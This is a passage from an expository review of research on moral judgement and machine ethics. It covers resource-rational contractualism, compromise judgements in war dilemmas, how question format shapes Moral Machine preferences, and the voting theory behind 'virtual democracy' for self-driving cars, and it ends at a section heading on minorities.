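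The theory drew 27 published commentaries. Lieder, Cheung and Maier, in *What is Morality for?*, object that agreement is not the only ideal that could lead people to rely on rules and rough calculations. People who wanted to do the most good for everyone, but had limited time to work out how, would rely on them too. If several ideals lead to the same shortcuts, then finding that people use those shortcuts is not evidence for any particular ideal.

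In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd points out that many people think it wrong to harm animals or to ruin the world for later generations, though neither group can bargain or has anything to offer in a negotiation. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) questions whether limits on mental capacity alone determine which method of judgement a person uses.

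In their reply to commentaries, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues revise parts of the theory and say that the commentaries clarified its limits. The original article had already stated that the theory was not meant to explain all of moral thought. In *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have begun work on a probabilistic model, which the theory needs to make predictions as definite as those about John's hook.

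Other papers propose using the theory in machines. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems should aim at agreements of mutual benefit and use less demanding approximations when resources are short. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), designed for social robots and chatbots, relies on explicit principles. It uses the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's test, under which a principle is a valid basis for agreement only if nobody could reasonably reject it. Both papers make recommendations, and the experiments on John and Hank cannot establish that machines ought to reason this way.

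### Compromises in a war

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) let people give intermediate answers, whereas the experiments so far asked for a yes or a no. In the dilemma, one country is certain to win a war. It can fight the enemy's army, which kills soldiers on both sides, or bomb civilians, which ends the war sooner. It can also combine the two. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers will die if there is no bombing. Each million civilians sacrificed saves 2 million soldiers, and at most 3 million civilians can be sacrificed.

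The 1,745 participants, all US adults, judged 21 such scenarios twice. The number of soldiers saved per civilian ranged from 1.17 to 7. In the baseline version, the soldiers were conscripts and the civilians had opposed the war. Each participant also saw a version in which either the soldiers had volunteered or the civilians had supported the war.

Fifteen of the 21 scenarios offered an intermediate option, and 71% of participants chose one at least once. Those who compromised did so in 58% of the scenarios that allowed it. With only two options, each of these compromises would have been recorded as a preference for one extreme.

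Guzmán and colleagues then checked whether the answers were consistent. Suppose a participant spares 2 million civilians and saves 2 million soldiers when she could have spared 1 million and saved 5 million. In another scenario, she spares 1 million civilians and saves 4 million soldiers when she could have spared 2 million and saved 3 million. She has refused to sacrifice 1 million civilians to save 3 million more soldiers, but agreed to do so to save 1 million more. No stable ranking of the options allows both choices. Economists call the requirement that choices fit such a ranking the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

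Random answers to the 21 scenarios break the axiom a median of 61 times. In the baseline version, 71% of participants and 59% of those who compromised never broke it, so the compromises were not random errors.

The researchers summarised the average answers with a function that gives each outcome a degree of rightness. Its parameter for how readily people exchange one kind of life for the other came out close to 2, and with that value it simplifies to

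v = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

where c is the number of civilians spared, s the number of soldiers saved, and α the weight on civilians. The estimate of α was 0.61 in the baseline version, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. Because of the square roots, each further life of the same kind adds less. The next table applies the function to the scenario with 6 million soldiers, next to a model that simply adds up weighted lives.

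| Civilians spared, soldiers saved (millions) | Adding up, α = 0.61 | Fitted function, α = 0.61 | Fitted function, α = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0 | 1.83 | 1.35 | 1.55 |
| 2, 2 | 2.00 | 1.99 | **1.90** |
| 1, 4 | 2.17 | **2.03** | 1.79 |
| 0, 6 | **2.34** | 1.53 | 1.10 |

Adding up the two sides always favours an extreme, unless they balance exactly. The fitted function favours a compromise, and a different compromise when the soldiers are volunteers. But the function describes an average, which would also fall in the middle if some people chose one extreme and the rest chose the other, so the individual answers are better evidence that people favour compromise.

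Guzmán and colleagues argued that the results refute Greene's dual-process theory, in which an emotional alarm forbids harming the innocent while conscious reasoning counts lives. They reasoned that if the alarm were non-negotiable, nobody would compromise. Greene replied that his theory allows for compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) responded that the theory still cannot produce consistent compromises.

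The original article goes too far in claiming that conscious reasoning could not do so either, because a person would have to track up to 435 comparisons. Apart from rounding, somebody who deliberately spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers every time satisfies the axiom without remembering anything, because the halfway point always has the largest product of c and s. Not everyone can have done this, since the average share of soldiers saved rose as each sacrificed civilian saved more of them. But consistency alone does not show whether a judgement was intuitive.

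### What would separate these models from weighted features

A modeller can add a feature for almost anything. A weighted-feature model will match the answers about John if "more people are interested than the lake can bear" has a negative weight, and it will favour compromises in the war if the number of lives is replaced with its square root. So good predictions on the same stories would not distinguish the models.

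Universalization and a learned weight for the number of interested people give different predictions for new stories. Universalization implies, without new data, that the number should matter wherever there is a threshold, and Levine and colleagues did find similar results for mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams. It also implies that the number should stop mattering when the threshold disappears. A model that had only learned a weight for the number would get that case wrong.

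The informative cases for testing bargaining models keep the total benefit fixed and change who receives it. If Hank's gain exceeds his neighbour's loss, a model that adds up welfare allows him to paint the house whether or not the neighbour gets any of the money, whereas a bargaining model allows it only if the neighbour gets enough to agree.

The Moral Machine's data cannot settle any of these questions, because its users never learned how many other cars would face the same choice, could not compensate anybody, and had only two outcomes to choose from.

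## Whether the preferences hold when the question changes

Moral Machine users had to pick one of two outcomes, and in an age dilemma every answer counted for either the young or the old. Users who thought a car should ignore age had no way to say so. The survey's results might therefore reflect its format as much as people's settled values. One way to test this is to change the question and see which preferences remain.

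### An option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should act when lives are at stake. The study had one question for each Moral Machine attribute except species. About half of the participants could only choose which group the car should kill, for example children or elderly people. As mentioned earlier, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The other participants could also choose to have the car treat both groups' lives equally.

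Among participants who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. Among those who could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did so for gender and about 80% for age. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

Bigman and Gray then reworded the third option for 843 Americans, so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose this option for gender, fitness and status, but 53.1% now wanted the car to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers. In another study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considers only the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considers age, gender and status. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who wanted the car to favour children had to accept that it would favour people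 of higher status too.

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) object to the original wording, in which the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. One could just as truthfully say that a car that treats children and elderly people equally kills them indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Awad and colleagues point out that after the rewording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. (The printed version says "to 27%", apparently an editing slip.) The wording may not explain the whole drop, because the participants also changed, from samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity to volunteers on Mechanical Turk. If the question about age was among those in that half, a fall of 27 points would still have left about 53% in favour of equality.

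The reply also includes new data from an optional page at the end of a Moral Machine session, where 585,531 users set a slider for each of the nine attributes. The age slider, for instance, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and users could put it in the middle to treat the two equally.

| Attribute | Bigman and Gray, with an equality option | Moral Machine sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 97.9% equal, 92.6% after rewording | Mostly equal |
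| Fit or unfit | 88.8% equal after rewording | Mostly equal |
| Higher or lower status | 84.7% equal after rewording | Mostly equal |
| Pedestrians or passengers | Mostly equal | Mostly equal |
| Inaction or action | Mostly equal | Mostly equal |
| Young or old | About 80% equal | Towards the young |
| Lawful or unlawful | Mostly equal, but 53.1% for the lawful after rewording | Towards the lawful |
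| More or fewer people | Save more | Towards more |
| Humans or pets | Not asked | Towards humans |

("Mostly equal" means that equality was the most common answer.)

The two teams disagree less than they appear to in their exchange. When people have the option to treat everyone equally, they usually take it for gender, fitness and status, so the Moral Machine's results on these three attributes are poor evidence of how people want cars to behave. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this for status, where users had favoured executives over homeless people.

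The two methods clearly conflict only on age, and neither is conclusive. Bigman and Gray asked about a general policy, which may lead people to give the respectable answer. But each slider started at an estimate based on the user's own thirteen answers. The age slider would usually have started at a position favouring the young, and people tend to adjust a suggested value too little. Awad and colleagues found much the same pattern when they counted only the sliders that users had moved, but those had the same starting positions. Starting each slider at a random position would show how much the starting position affects the results.

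Awad and colleagues also argue that users who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves and chosen on other grounds. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. The survey therefore shows that people use age when they choose. But someone forced to break a tie may use age and still prefer a car that ignores age.

### Approving of a car and buying it

Moral Machine users judged each crash from the outside, whereas Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked people to imagine being in the car. They ran six online surveys of Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. In one, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

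People who approved of the sacrifice did not necessarily want a car that would make it. In a survey of 259 people, participants still leaned towards calling the sacrifice moral when they imagined a family member in the car with them. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would make the sacrifice was 19 on a scale of 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protects its passengers. Another 267 people divided 100 points among several types of car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy for themselves.

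People did not like the idea of making such cars compulsory either. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could result in more deaths overall, because people would put off switching to a technology that prevents ordinary accidents.

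The gap appeared with several kinds of question, so no single kind is likely to explain it. However, nobody in these surveys bought anything, and participants stated their intentions just after imagining their own deaths, which few people do when buying a car. Bonnefon and colleagues say the gap reflects opinion at the very beginning of a new public issue and may not last.

A person can believe, without contradiction, that a car should sacrifice her as its passenger and still not want to own it. But a model fitted to people's answers to one of these questions would predict their answers to the other badly, and Moral Machine participants judged only what the car should do.

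### Driving instead of reading

People might also choose differently when driving than when clicking on a drawing. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) reports the virtual-reality driving study whose data Sivill later modelled. Of the 189 participants in the analysis, all but 7 spared the larger group when it was two or six people against one, and all but 12 when it was four against one. They also tended to spare the younger of two people. Both preferences are among the Moral Machine's three strongest. Putting the single person on a sidewalk made surprisingly little difference.

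In some trials, drivers could save a group on the road only by steering off a cliff. They consistently sacrificed themselves to save five or more people, and the best-fitting threshold lay between four and five. Faulhaber and colleagues add that about half were willing to do so for one person, although the smallest group they describe in these trials is two. This is far more self-sacrifice than the survey answers reported by Bonnefon and colleagues would suggest, but the cliff was virtual and the drivers were in no real danger.

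In *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019), Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues gave participants, mostly students, the same kinds of dilemma as text and as a realistic road scene, some on a monitor and some in a headset. Across the versions, participants saved children in about 90% of cases, women in about 60% and elderly people in about 10%. The clearest difference was that participants in one of the two studies valued elderly people more in the realistic scenes. This may be more because the elderly figures were hard to recognise than because participants' values changed, since some said they took longer to tell these figures from other adults.

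Under severe time pressure, when participants had only 1.2 to 1.6 seconds instead of about 4, the effects of youth, old age and gender shrank by 37%, 36% and 38% of their average size in that study, respectively (the figure for gender is uncertain). Pressing the wrong button or misjudging somebody's age would produce this kind of pattern.

Answers to the classic trolley cases are more sensitive to the medium. In *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016), 10% of participants who read about the footbridge case thought it acceptable to push the man, and 10% said they would do it. In virtual reality, 63.3% chose to push him. The percentages and the test statistic are consistent with groups of only 30 people each, but the difference is large. In the logistic model, it corresponds to a change in utility of 2.74, almost twice the 1.41 difference between the switch and footbridge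 cases in the survey of 42 countries.

The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (2025) lists smaller shifts in the same direction. In one study of the trolley case, 95% of participants chose the sacrifice in virtual reality, compared with 76% in text. Higher arousal went with more sacrifices in that study but fewer in another, so emotion does not offer a simple explanation. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that traffic dilemmas may be less sensitive to the format because they mostly ask people to compare victims, whereas in trolley cases a rule against killing conflicts with saving more lives.

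Judgements about minor traffic incidents seem less robust. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked 457 ethicists to rate drivers' conduct on a ten-point scale. In one story, a parent taking a child to school either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red. About half the ethicists read the stories and the rest watched animated clips. Viewers rated drivers who obeyed the rules 1.66 points higher than those who broke them, but readers rated the obedient drivers 1.37 points lower. Pooling all the answers would leave a difference of only 0.14 points, which could give the impression that ethicists don't care about traffic rules. The readers' preference for rule-breakers contradicts an earlier study with similar materials, so it may depend on details of the text.

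### Harm that is only likely

Moral Machine users knew exactly who would die, whereas a car on the road would have to act on probabilities. Bonnefon and colleagues also used scenarios with certain outcomes, but they describe a harder case in which the outcomes are uncertain. A car can avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall, and its passenger is more likely to survive hitting the wall than the rider is to survive being hit by the car.

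A modeller could extend a fitted model to cases where death is uncertain by multiplying the utility of each life by the probability of losing it. Suppose every life has a utility of 0.5, the rider has a 60% chance of dying if the car stays on course, and the passenger has a 10% chance of dying if it swerves. Swerving is then better by 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.25, and the logistic choice rule predicts that 56% of people would choose it. This method assumes that people weigh lives by probability in the same way, which modellers cannot test using answers to dilemmas where the deaths are certain. People might disregard small risks, for example, or object to moving any risk onto somebody who was safe.

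Beliefs about risk seem to affect people's choices even in studies not designed to examine them. Some participants in Faulhaber and colleagues' study said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone, and one had driven into the group instead of off the cliff for that reason. Faulhaber and colleagues also consider whether participants spared children partly because a collision is more likely to kill a child. If so, a model's weight for youth partly measures what people believe about injuries. Sütfeld and colleagues wrote in 2019 that studies of traffic dilemmas had not yet systematically examined the expected severity of a collision.

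### Asking the same person again

Even if the format stays the same, a person may answer differently on another day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session with a changed layout, and three of these were meant to be controversial. In one, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, has waited 5 years and has an elderly dependent, while the second would gain 20 years, has waited 3 and has no elderly dependents. The patients also differ in weight and in how much they could work.

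Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of times a participant chose the patient they chose more often. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, average stability was at least 99% on the easy questions and 86% to 88% on the controversial ones. Only five people were perfectly stable. If a participant's stability on a question is 86%, two of their answers to it, picked at random, will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Boerstler and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their verdict on trolley-type dilemmas.

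However, the 53 to 47 split in the example above came mostly from people disagreeing with one another rather than guessing. Somebody who tossed a coin every time would have a stability of only about 60%, which is lower than the stability people showed.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the reversals either. Participants had to confirm every choice and went back to change fewer than 2% of them, and they took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. Reversals were more common when a person's estimated weights gave the two patients similar totals, as the logistic choice rule predicts, though the weights came partly from the same answers, which may exaggerate the relationship. Somebody who considers two patients equally deserving may also choose differently on different days without changing her mind.

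Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two models of the same person matched on 80% of pairs, and those from models of two different people matched on 73%. This gap understates how much more consistent people are with themselves than with others, because each single-session model was fitted to only 60 answers, whereas the models of different people used all of each person's sessions. The team also tested an artificial respondent that always followed fixed rules, and predictions from models of its different sessions matched on only 89% of pairs.

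### Random reversals and format effects in a model

Random reversals limit how accurate any model can be. If a person chooses a certain patient 86% of the time, even a model with her exact weights will mispredict about 14% of her answers to that question. More data can bring a model closer to this limit but cannot raise it. Neural networks levelled off at about 77% accuracy on the Moral Machine data, probably because of both such reversals and disagreement between people. Giving each person their own weights can account for the disagreement but not the reversals, and researchers need to repeat questions to measure how much each contributes.

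Reversals also make the estimated weights smaller. This does little harm if all the weights shrink by the same proportion, as they roughly did under time pressure, but careless clicking shrinks the weights of strong preferences proportionally more than those of weak ones. Suppose people click at random in a tenth of cases. A preference that 99% of them share then appears as 94%, and the estimated difference in utility falls from 4.6 to 2.8. A preference that 69% share appears as 67%, and the estimate falls only from 0.80 to 0.71.

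Format effects, like self-selection, do not average out as the sample grows. Let b be the difference between the share of people who give an answer in the survey's format and the share who would give it in the format that matters for the model's purpose. The expected squared error of the survey's figure is

b² + σ²/n

where σ² is the variance of a single answer and n the number of independent answers. The second term disappears as n grows, but b² stays the same. In Bigman and Gray's two-option question, the 87.7% who saved women correspond to a utility difference of 1.96, which is a large weight. Forty million such answers would give a very precise estimate of that weight without revealing that nearly everyone wants cars to ignore gender.

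Held-out answers come from the same format, so testing the model on them does not expose the problem. To measure b, researchers have to assign people to different formats at random, as Bigman and Gray did.

Calling b a bias assumes that people have a settled preference and that one of the formats reveals it. Awad and colleagues suggest in their reply that people's preferences may be fragmented and inconsistent. In that case, no format gives the true answer, and a modeller has to use the question that most resembles the decision the model is meant to inform. If that decision is a policy for every car, the question should probably be about policies.

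## Letting learned models of voters decide

A car that has to act in a fraction of a second needs a single instruction, even when people disagree about what it should do. There is no time to hold a vote, but researchers can learn a model of each voter's preferences in advance and use the models' predictions as votes. This approach is called virtual democracy. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) built such a system from Moral Machine data in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They intend it only for emergencies in which the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle what it should do.

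### Three ways to count votes

A voting rule starts from a preference profile, the collection of all voters' rankings of the options. With two options, the usual rules all pick the one most voters prefer, but with three or more they can pick different winners. Suppose a car can stay in its lane, swerve left or swerve right, and 19 voters rank these options as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
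|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stay | Left | Right |
| 4 | Stay | Right | Left |
| 2 | Left | Stay | Right |
| 4 | Left | Right | Stay |
| 6 | Right | Left | Stay |

Plurality counts only first places, so "stay" wins with 7 votes against 6 for each of the others. With m options, the Borda count gives m − 1 points for a first place, m − 2 for a second, and so on down to zero. "Left" wins with 21 points, ahead of "right" with 20 and "stay" with 16. Copeland's rule compares the options two at a time and elects the one that wins the most contests. "Right" beats each of the others by 10 votes to 9, so it wins.

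The Borda winner can also change when a losing option disappears. If the car cannot stay in its lane, the same voters, with the same rankings, prefer right to left by 10 to 9. This would be awkward for a system that faces a different set of options in every emergency.

### From answers to one set of weights

The first of the method's four steps is to collect comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 Moral Machine answers from 1,303,778 people. They described each outcome with 23 features: the number of each of the twenty characters, the total number of characters, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. No feature records whether the car has to swerve, so the model cannot represent a preference for staying on course.

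The second step learns a separate set of weights for each voter with the Thurstone–Mosteller model, in which utilities vary at random. Let x be the list of an option's features and w the voter's weights, so that w·x is the weighted sum. The option's utility is then

Uₓ ~ Normal(w·x, ½)

where ½ is the variance. The random parts of different options are independent, and the voter prefers whichever option has the higher utility. The difference between two such utilities has a variance of 1, so

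P(the voter prefers x to z) = Φ(w·(x − z))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The curve has nearly the same shape as the logistic one, though on a different scale. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 84% instead of 73%. For each voter, Noothigattu and colleagues look for the weights that make the actual answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

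The third step averages the weights of all N voters:

w̄ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)/N

A car could not run 1.3 million models in an emergency, but researchers can calculate this average beforehand. Ideally, the averaged model would reproduce the mix of rankings that the voters' models produce together. Noothigattu and colleagues found no straightforward way to compute such a model, so they matched utilities instead. They proved that w̄ comes as close as possible to the voters' average utility for every option.

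In the last step, the car chooses the option with the highest w̄·x. It doesn't count votes, but the researchers' main theorem shows that almost any voting rule, applied to the averaged model, would pick the same option.

### Why the choice of rule stops mattering

The theorem depends on a relation called swap dominance. Let π(σ) be the share of voters whose ranking is σ, and let σᵃᵇ be the same ranking with options a and b exchanged. Option a swap-dominates option b if

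π(σ) ≥ π(σᵃᵇ) for every ranking σ that places a above b.

For example, suppose that 30% of voters rank three options as a, b, c and 20% as b, a, c. Another 20% rank them a, c, b and 10% b, c, a. Finally, 15% rank them c, a, b and 5% c, b, a. In each of these pairs, the ranking that puts a above b is more common, so a swap-dominates b.

The theorem covers every voting rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic. An anonymous rule ignores who cast which vote, and a neutral rule treats all options alike. Under a monotonic rule, moving a winning option up in somebody's ranking never makes that option lose or a losing option win. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all qualify.

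No such rule can elect b without also electing a. Suppose one elected b but not a. In each pair of rankings in the example, the ranking that favours a has a surplus of 10% of the voters. If those voters exchange a and b in their rankings, b rises and a falls, so by monotonicity a still cannot win. But the new profile is the old one with a and b exchanged, so a must win by neutrality, which is a contradiction.

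In a Thurstone–Mosteller model, an option with a higher average utility always swap-dominates one with a lower average. Any two utilities that put a above b would put b above a if the options exchanged them, and the higher number is more likely to belong to the option with the higher average. This leads to the paper's Theorem 4.1. If A is a set of options, Π(A) the profile that the model generates for them, and f a rule with the three properties, then

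if μₐ ≥ μₓ for every x in A, then a ∈ f(Π(A)),

where μ is an option's average utility and f returns the winner, or all the winners in a tie. The theorem also holds for the Plackett–Luce model, whose choice probabilities for two options follow the logistic rule.

Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that the Borda and Copeland results are stable with either model, meaning that a winner still wins when other options are removed. The switch from left to right therefore cannot happen. The 19-voter profile could not come from a single Thurstone–Mosteller model, because the three rules could not elect three different options under one.

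### How averaging can overrule the voters

However, a real electorate can produce such a profile, and the theorem applies only after averaging, which may already have changed the winner. Suppose three voters choose between two options that differ in one feature, and their weights on this feature are −1, −1 and 3.

| | Weight | Probability of choosing the option with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| First voter | −1 | 0.16 |
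| Second voter | −1 | 0.16 |
| Third voter | 3 | 0.999 |
| Average of the three probabilities | | 0.44 |
| Model with the average weight | 1/3 | 0.63 |

The option with the feature would lose if the voters' individual models voted. It would receive 44% of the vote if each model divided its vote according to its probabilities, and one vote in three if each model cast a whole vote for the more probable option. But the average weight is positive, so the averaged model chooses the option with the feature. In the profile generated by that model, this option has a 63% majority, and plurality, Borda and Copeland all elect it, as the theorem requires.

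Counting whole votes and adding up probabilities can give different totals in other cases. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which uses language models to stand in for voters, points out that a better estimate of one person's probability doesn't change a count of whole votes unless the estimate crosses 50%. Adding up probabilities removes this threshold.

The third voter prevails because her weight is three times as large as the others'. The random part of utility has the same variance for everyone in this model, so a large weight means that a feature settles a voter's answers very reliably. She may be so consistent because she cares a great deal, but she may also just be a careful respondent or someone who follows a simple rule. Kim and colleagues describe the method as ensuring "global utility maximization". That would be a good description only if a unit of utility meant the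 same for every voter, which their choices cannot show. (*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines what the same averaging does to minority groups.)

Researchers could avoid the reversal in this example by fitting a single weight to everyone's pooled answers. If the voters answer equally often, 44% of the answers favour the feature, and the fitted weight is about −0.15. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves more generally that if a logistic model of this kind can give every option its own score, fitting it to the population's pairwise preferences ranks the options in the same order as the Borda count. A model that computes its scores from weighted features may not be able to score every option separately.

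### What the 98% measures

To test how often averaging changes the result, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a vote among the learned models. They repeatedly picked a voter at random and drew a ranking from that voter's model, then applied the Borda count to the rankings. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the two procedures picked the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options. Agreement fell gradually to 95.1% with ten options.

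Reversals like the one in the example therefore seem to be rare with these models. With two options, they occurred in about 54 of the 3,000 dilemmas, and a few of those may be sampling errors in close votes.

But both procedures rely on the learned models, so the 98.2% does not measure agreement with real voters' decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen together. They could have held back some of each person's answers and checked whether the models predicted them, as Kim and colleagues did, but they report no such test on the Moral Machine data. If the learned models misrepresent the voters, an averaged model that agrees with them will be wrong too. The evidence is weaker still for the dilemmas with ten options, since Moral Machine users only chose between two.

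Agreement is also easy when majorities are large. In Agrawal and colleagues' data, the more popular answer to a dilemma received at most about 80% of the votes on average. If the test dilemmas were similar, few had close votes. Even the simple rule about pets and group size might have matched the vote in most cases, and without that comparison it is hard to say how impressive 98.2% agreement is.

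The researchers also tested the averaging step on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With five options, agreement with the Borda count rose to 93.9% as the number of voters grew. The simulations favoured averaging because the weights came from a single bell curve. In such a population, the voters' utility differences for any two options are spread evenly around the average difference, so most voters prefer the option that the average favours, apart from chance variation in small groups. Averaging and voting can choose different options when the weights are skewed, as in the example with −1, −1 and 3.

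### More weights than answers

Each voter made about 14 comparisons on average, and the model has 23 weights. One weight is redundant because the total number of characters is the sum of the twenty character counts, which leaves 22 weights to estimate from 14 answers. Unless some of a voter's comparisons overlap, many different sets of weights fit all 14 answers perfectly, even if the voter tossed a coin every time. These sets can predict different choices in the next dilemma.

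The answers also don't determine how large the weights are. Weights fitted to one person's answers alone can grow without limit, as in the example of Ben, who spared the old every time. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024) explain in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* that no set of weights fits best when some set puts the chosen option ahead in every comparison. Sur, Chen and Candès (2017) show in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* that the fitted weights also grow to infinity with the Φ curve.

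The simplest case is a voter who answers 14 dilemmas about a single feature and chooses the option with that feature every time.

| Weight | Probability that the model gives to all 14 answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 98% |
| 4 | 99.96% |

A voter who always favours the feature has no finite best weight, so how much that voter counts in the average depends on where the fitting program stops. For a voter who rejects the feature 11 times out of 14, the best weight is −0.79. Two such voters, with a combined weight of −1.58, would outweigh the perfectly consistent one if the program stopped at 1.5, but not if it stopped at 1.6.

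Noothigattu and colleagues describe plain maximum likelihood and mention no prior, penalty or stopping rule that would set the size of the weights. They note that the function they maximise is concave, which makes a maximum easy to find if one exists but does not guarantee that one does. It is therefore unclear what determined the size of many voters' weights in the system they tested.

The problem may have done limited damage. Multiplying everyone's weights by the same number leaves the winner unchanged, so only arbitrary differences between voters matter. The 98.2% agreement between the two procedures is also somewhat reassuring. Each model counts only once in a vote, however large its weights are, so the procedures would probably have disagreed more often if a few voters with huge weights had dominated the average. But the evaluation cannot show whether the fitting program selected a good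 set of weights from the many that fit a voter's answers, because both procedures use the set it selected.

The researchers concede that 14 comparisons may be too few for accurate models, and their simulations support this. With 20 features and 20 voters, the learned models led to the right winner among five options 74.6% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 88.2% after 100.

Their first reply is that much of the noise from careless or poorly informed answers cancels out when the models are combined. This is true of errors that are equally likely to go in either direction. In simulations with ten features and 30 comparisons per voter, using 40 voters instead of 20 raised accuracy from 84.3% to 89.3%, and with 1.3 million voters such errors should nearly vanish. Errors that most voters share, such as format effects, will remain. Inflated weights may not cancel either, because they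 belong to whichever voters happened to answer consistently.

The other reply is that hierarchical models like that of Kim and colleagues help. It is the stronger reply, because a shared prior would keep every voter's weights finite. But Noothigattu and colleagues tested a system without a shared prior, fitting each voter separately.

### Which rules withstand errors in the models

In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) left out the averaging step. They say averaging may significantly reduce accuracy. They were designing a system for allocating food donations, where there are few voters and no need for split-second decisions, so every voter's model can rank the options each time. Without averaging, the choice of voting rule matters again. They looked for rules likely to give the same result with the predicted rankings as with the voters' true rankings.

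They describe prediction errors with the Mallows model, which gives a predicted ranking σ the probability

P(σ) = φᵈ/Z

where d is the number of pairs of options that σ orders differently from the voter's true ranking, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The number φ sets how noisy the predictions are. Near 0 they are almost always right, and at 1 every ranking is equally likely. The model reverses two neighbouring options with probability φ/(1 + φ), and options far apart much less often. When φ is 0.25, it reverses neighbours 20% of the time, but a voter's first and tenth choices only about once in 40,000.

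φ depends on both a model's accuracy and which pairs it compares. If a model gets 90% of comparisons between neighbouring choices right, φ is 0.11. If it gets 90% of comparisons between first and tenth choices right, φ is about 0.71, and the model orders neighbours correctly only 58% of the time.

Kahng and colleagues prove that the Borda count is robust to such errors. If one option's average Borda score is far enough ahead of another's, the probability that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. The required lead depends on how accurate the models are.

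They also prove that a large family of other rules, including Copeland's rule, is not robust. When the majority's preferences between pairs of options form a consistent ranking, these rules follow that ranking. Suppose there are ten options, 55% of voters rank P first and Q second, and the other 45% rank Q first and P last. P beats every other option by 55 to 45, so Copeland elects it. If the voters are replaced with models that have a φ of 0.25, models of the first group put Q above P 20% of the time, which leaves P with 44% of the votes against Q. Models of the second group almost never make the opposite mistake, because P and Q are so far apart in their rankings. Q therefore beats P by about 56 to 44 and becomes the Copeland winner. Adding more voters of the same two kinds only makes this wrong result more certain, although P would still have won if its original majority had been more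 than 62.5%.

In this example, the Borda count elects Q with both the true and the predicted rankings. With the true rankings, Q averages 8.45 points and P 4.95. A rule is robust if prediction errors rarely change its result, but robustness does not make the result fair. Someone who believes P should win because most voters put it first has more reason to want better models than to switch to Borda.

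Kahng and colleagues also simulated elections with 100 voters and 40 options. When all the voters' true rankings varied around one common order, the Borda count reversed no pairs for noise levels φ up to 0.3. At higher noise levels, reversals quickly became rare as the gap between two options' scores grew. The simulations covered only Borda, so they do not show how often Copeland would fail in ordinary elections, as opposed to ones constructed to make it fail.

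All these results assume that each model errs independently and at random around its own voter's true ranking. Models of different voters may share a mistake, for example because they all lack a feature that matters or learned from the same restrictive question. Bigman and Gray made some participants choose between saving men and saving women. If models of those participants voted on the same two options, plurality, Borda and Copeland would all elect saving the women by a wide margin, although nearly everyone who could choose equal treatment did so.

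## What averaging does to minorities

When two groups of voters disagree about whom a car should save, averaging their weights produces a compromise that isn't necessarily fair. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton worked out how often the smaller group would get its way under the averaging step of Noothigattu and colleagues. They analysed a population of two groups, each perfectly uniform, because this case makes the effect of averaging easy to see. They don't claim that real groups are uniform.

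### The angle between two groups

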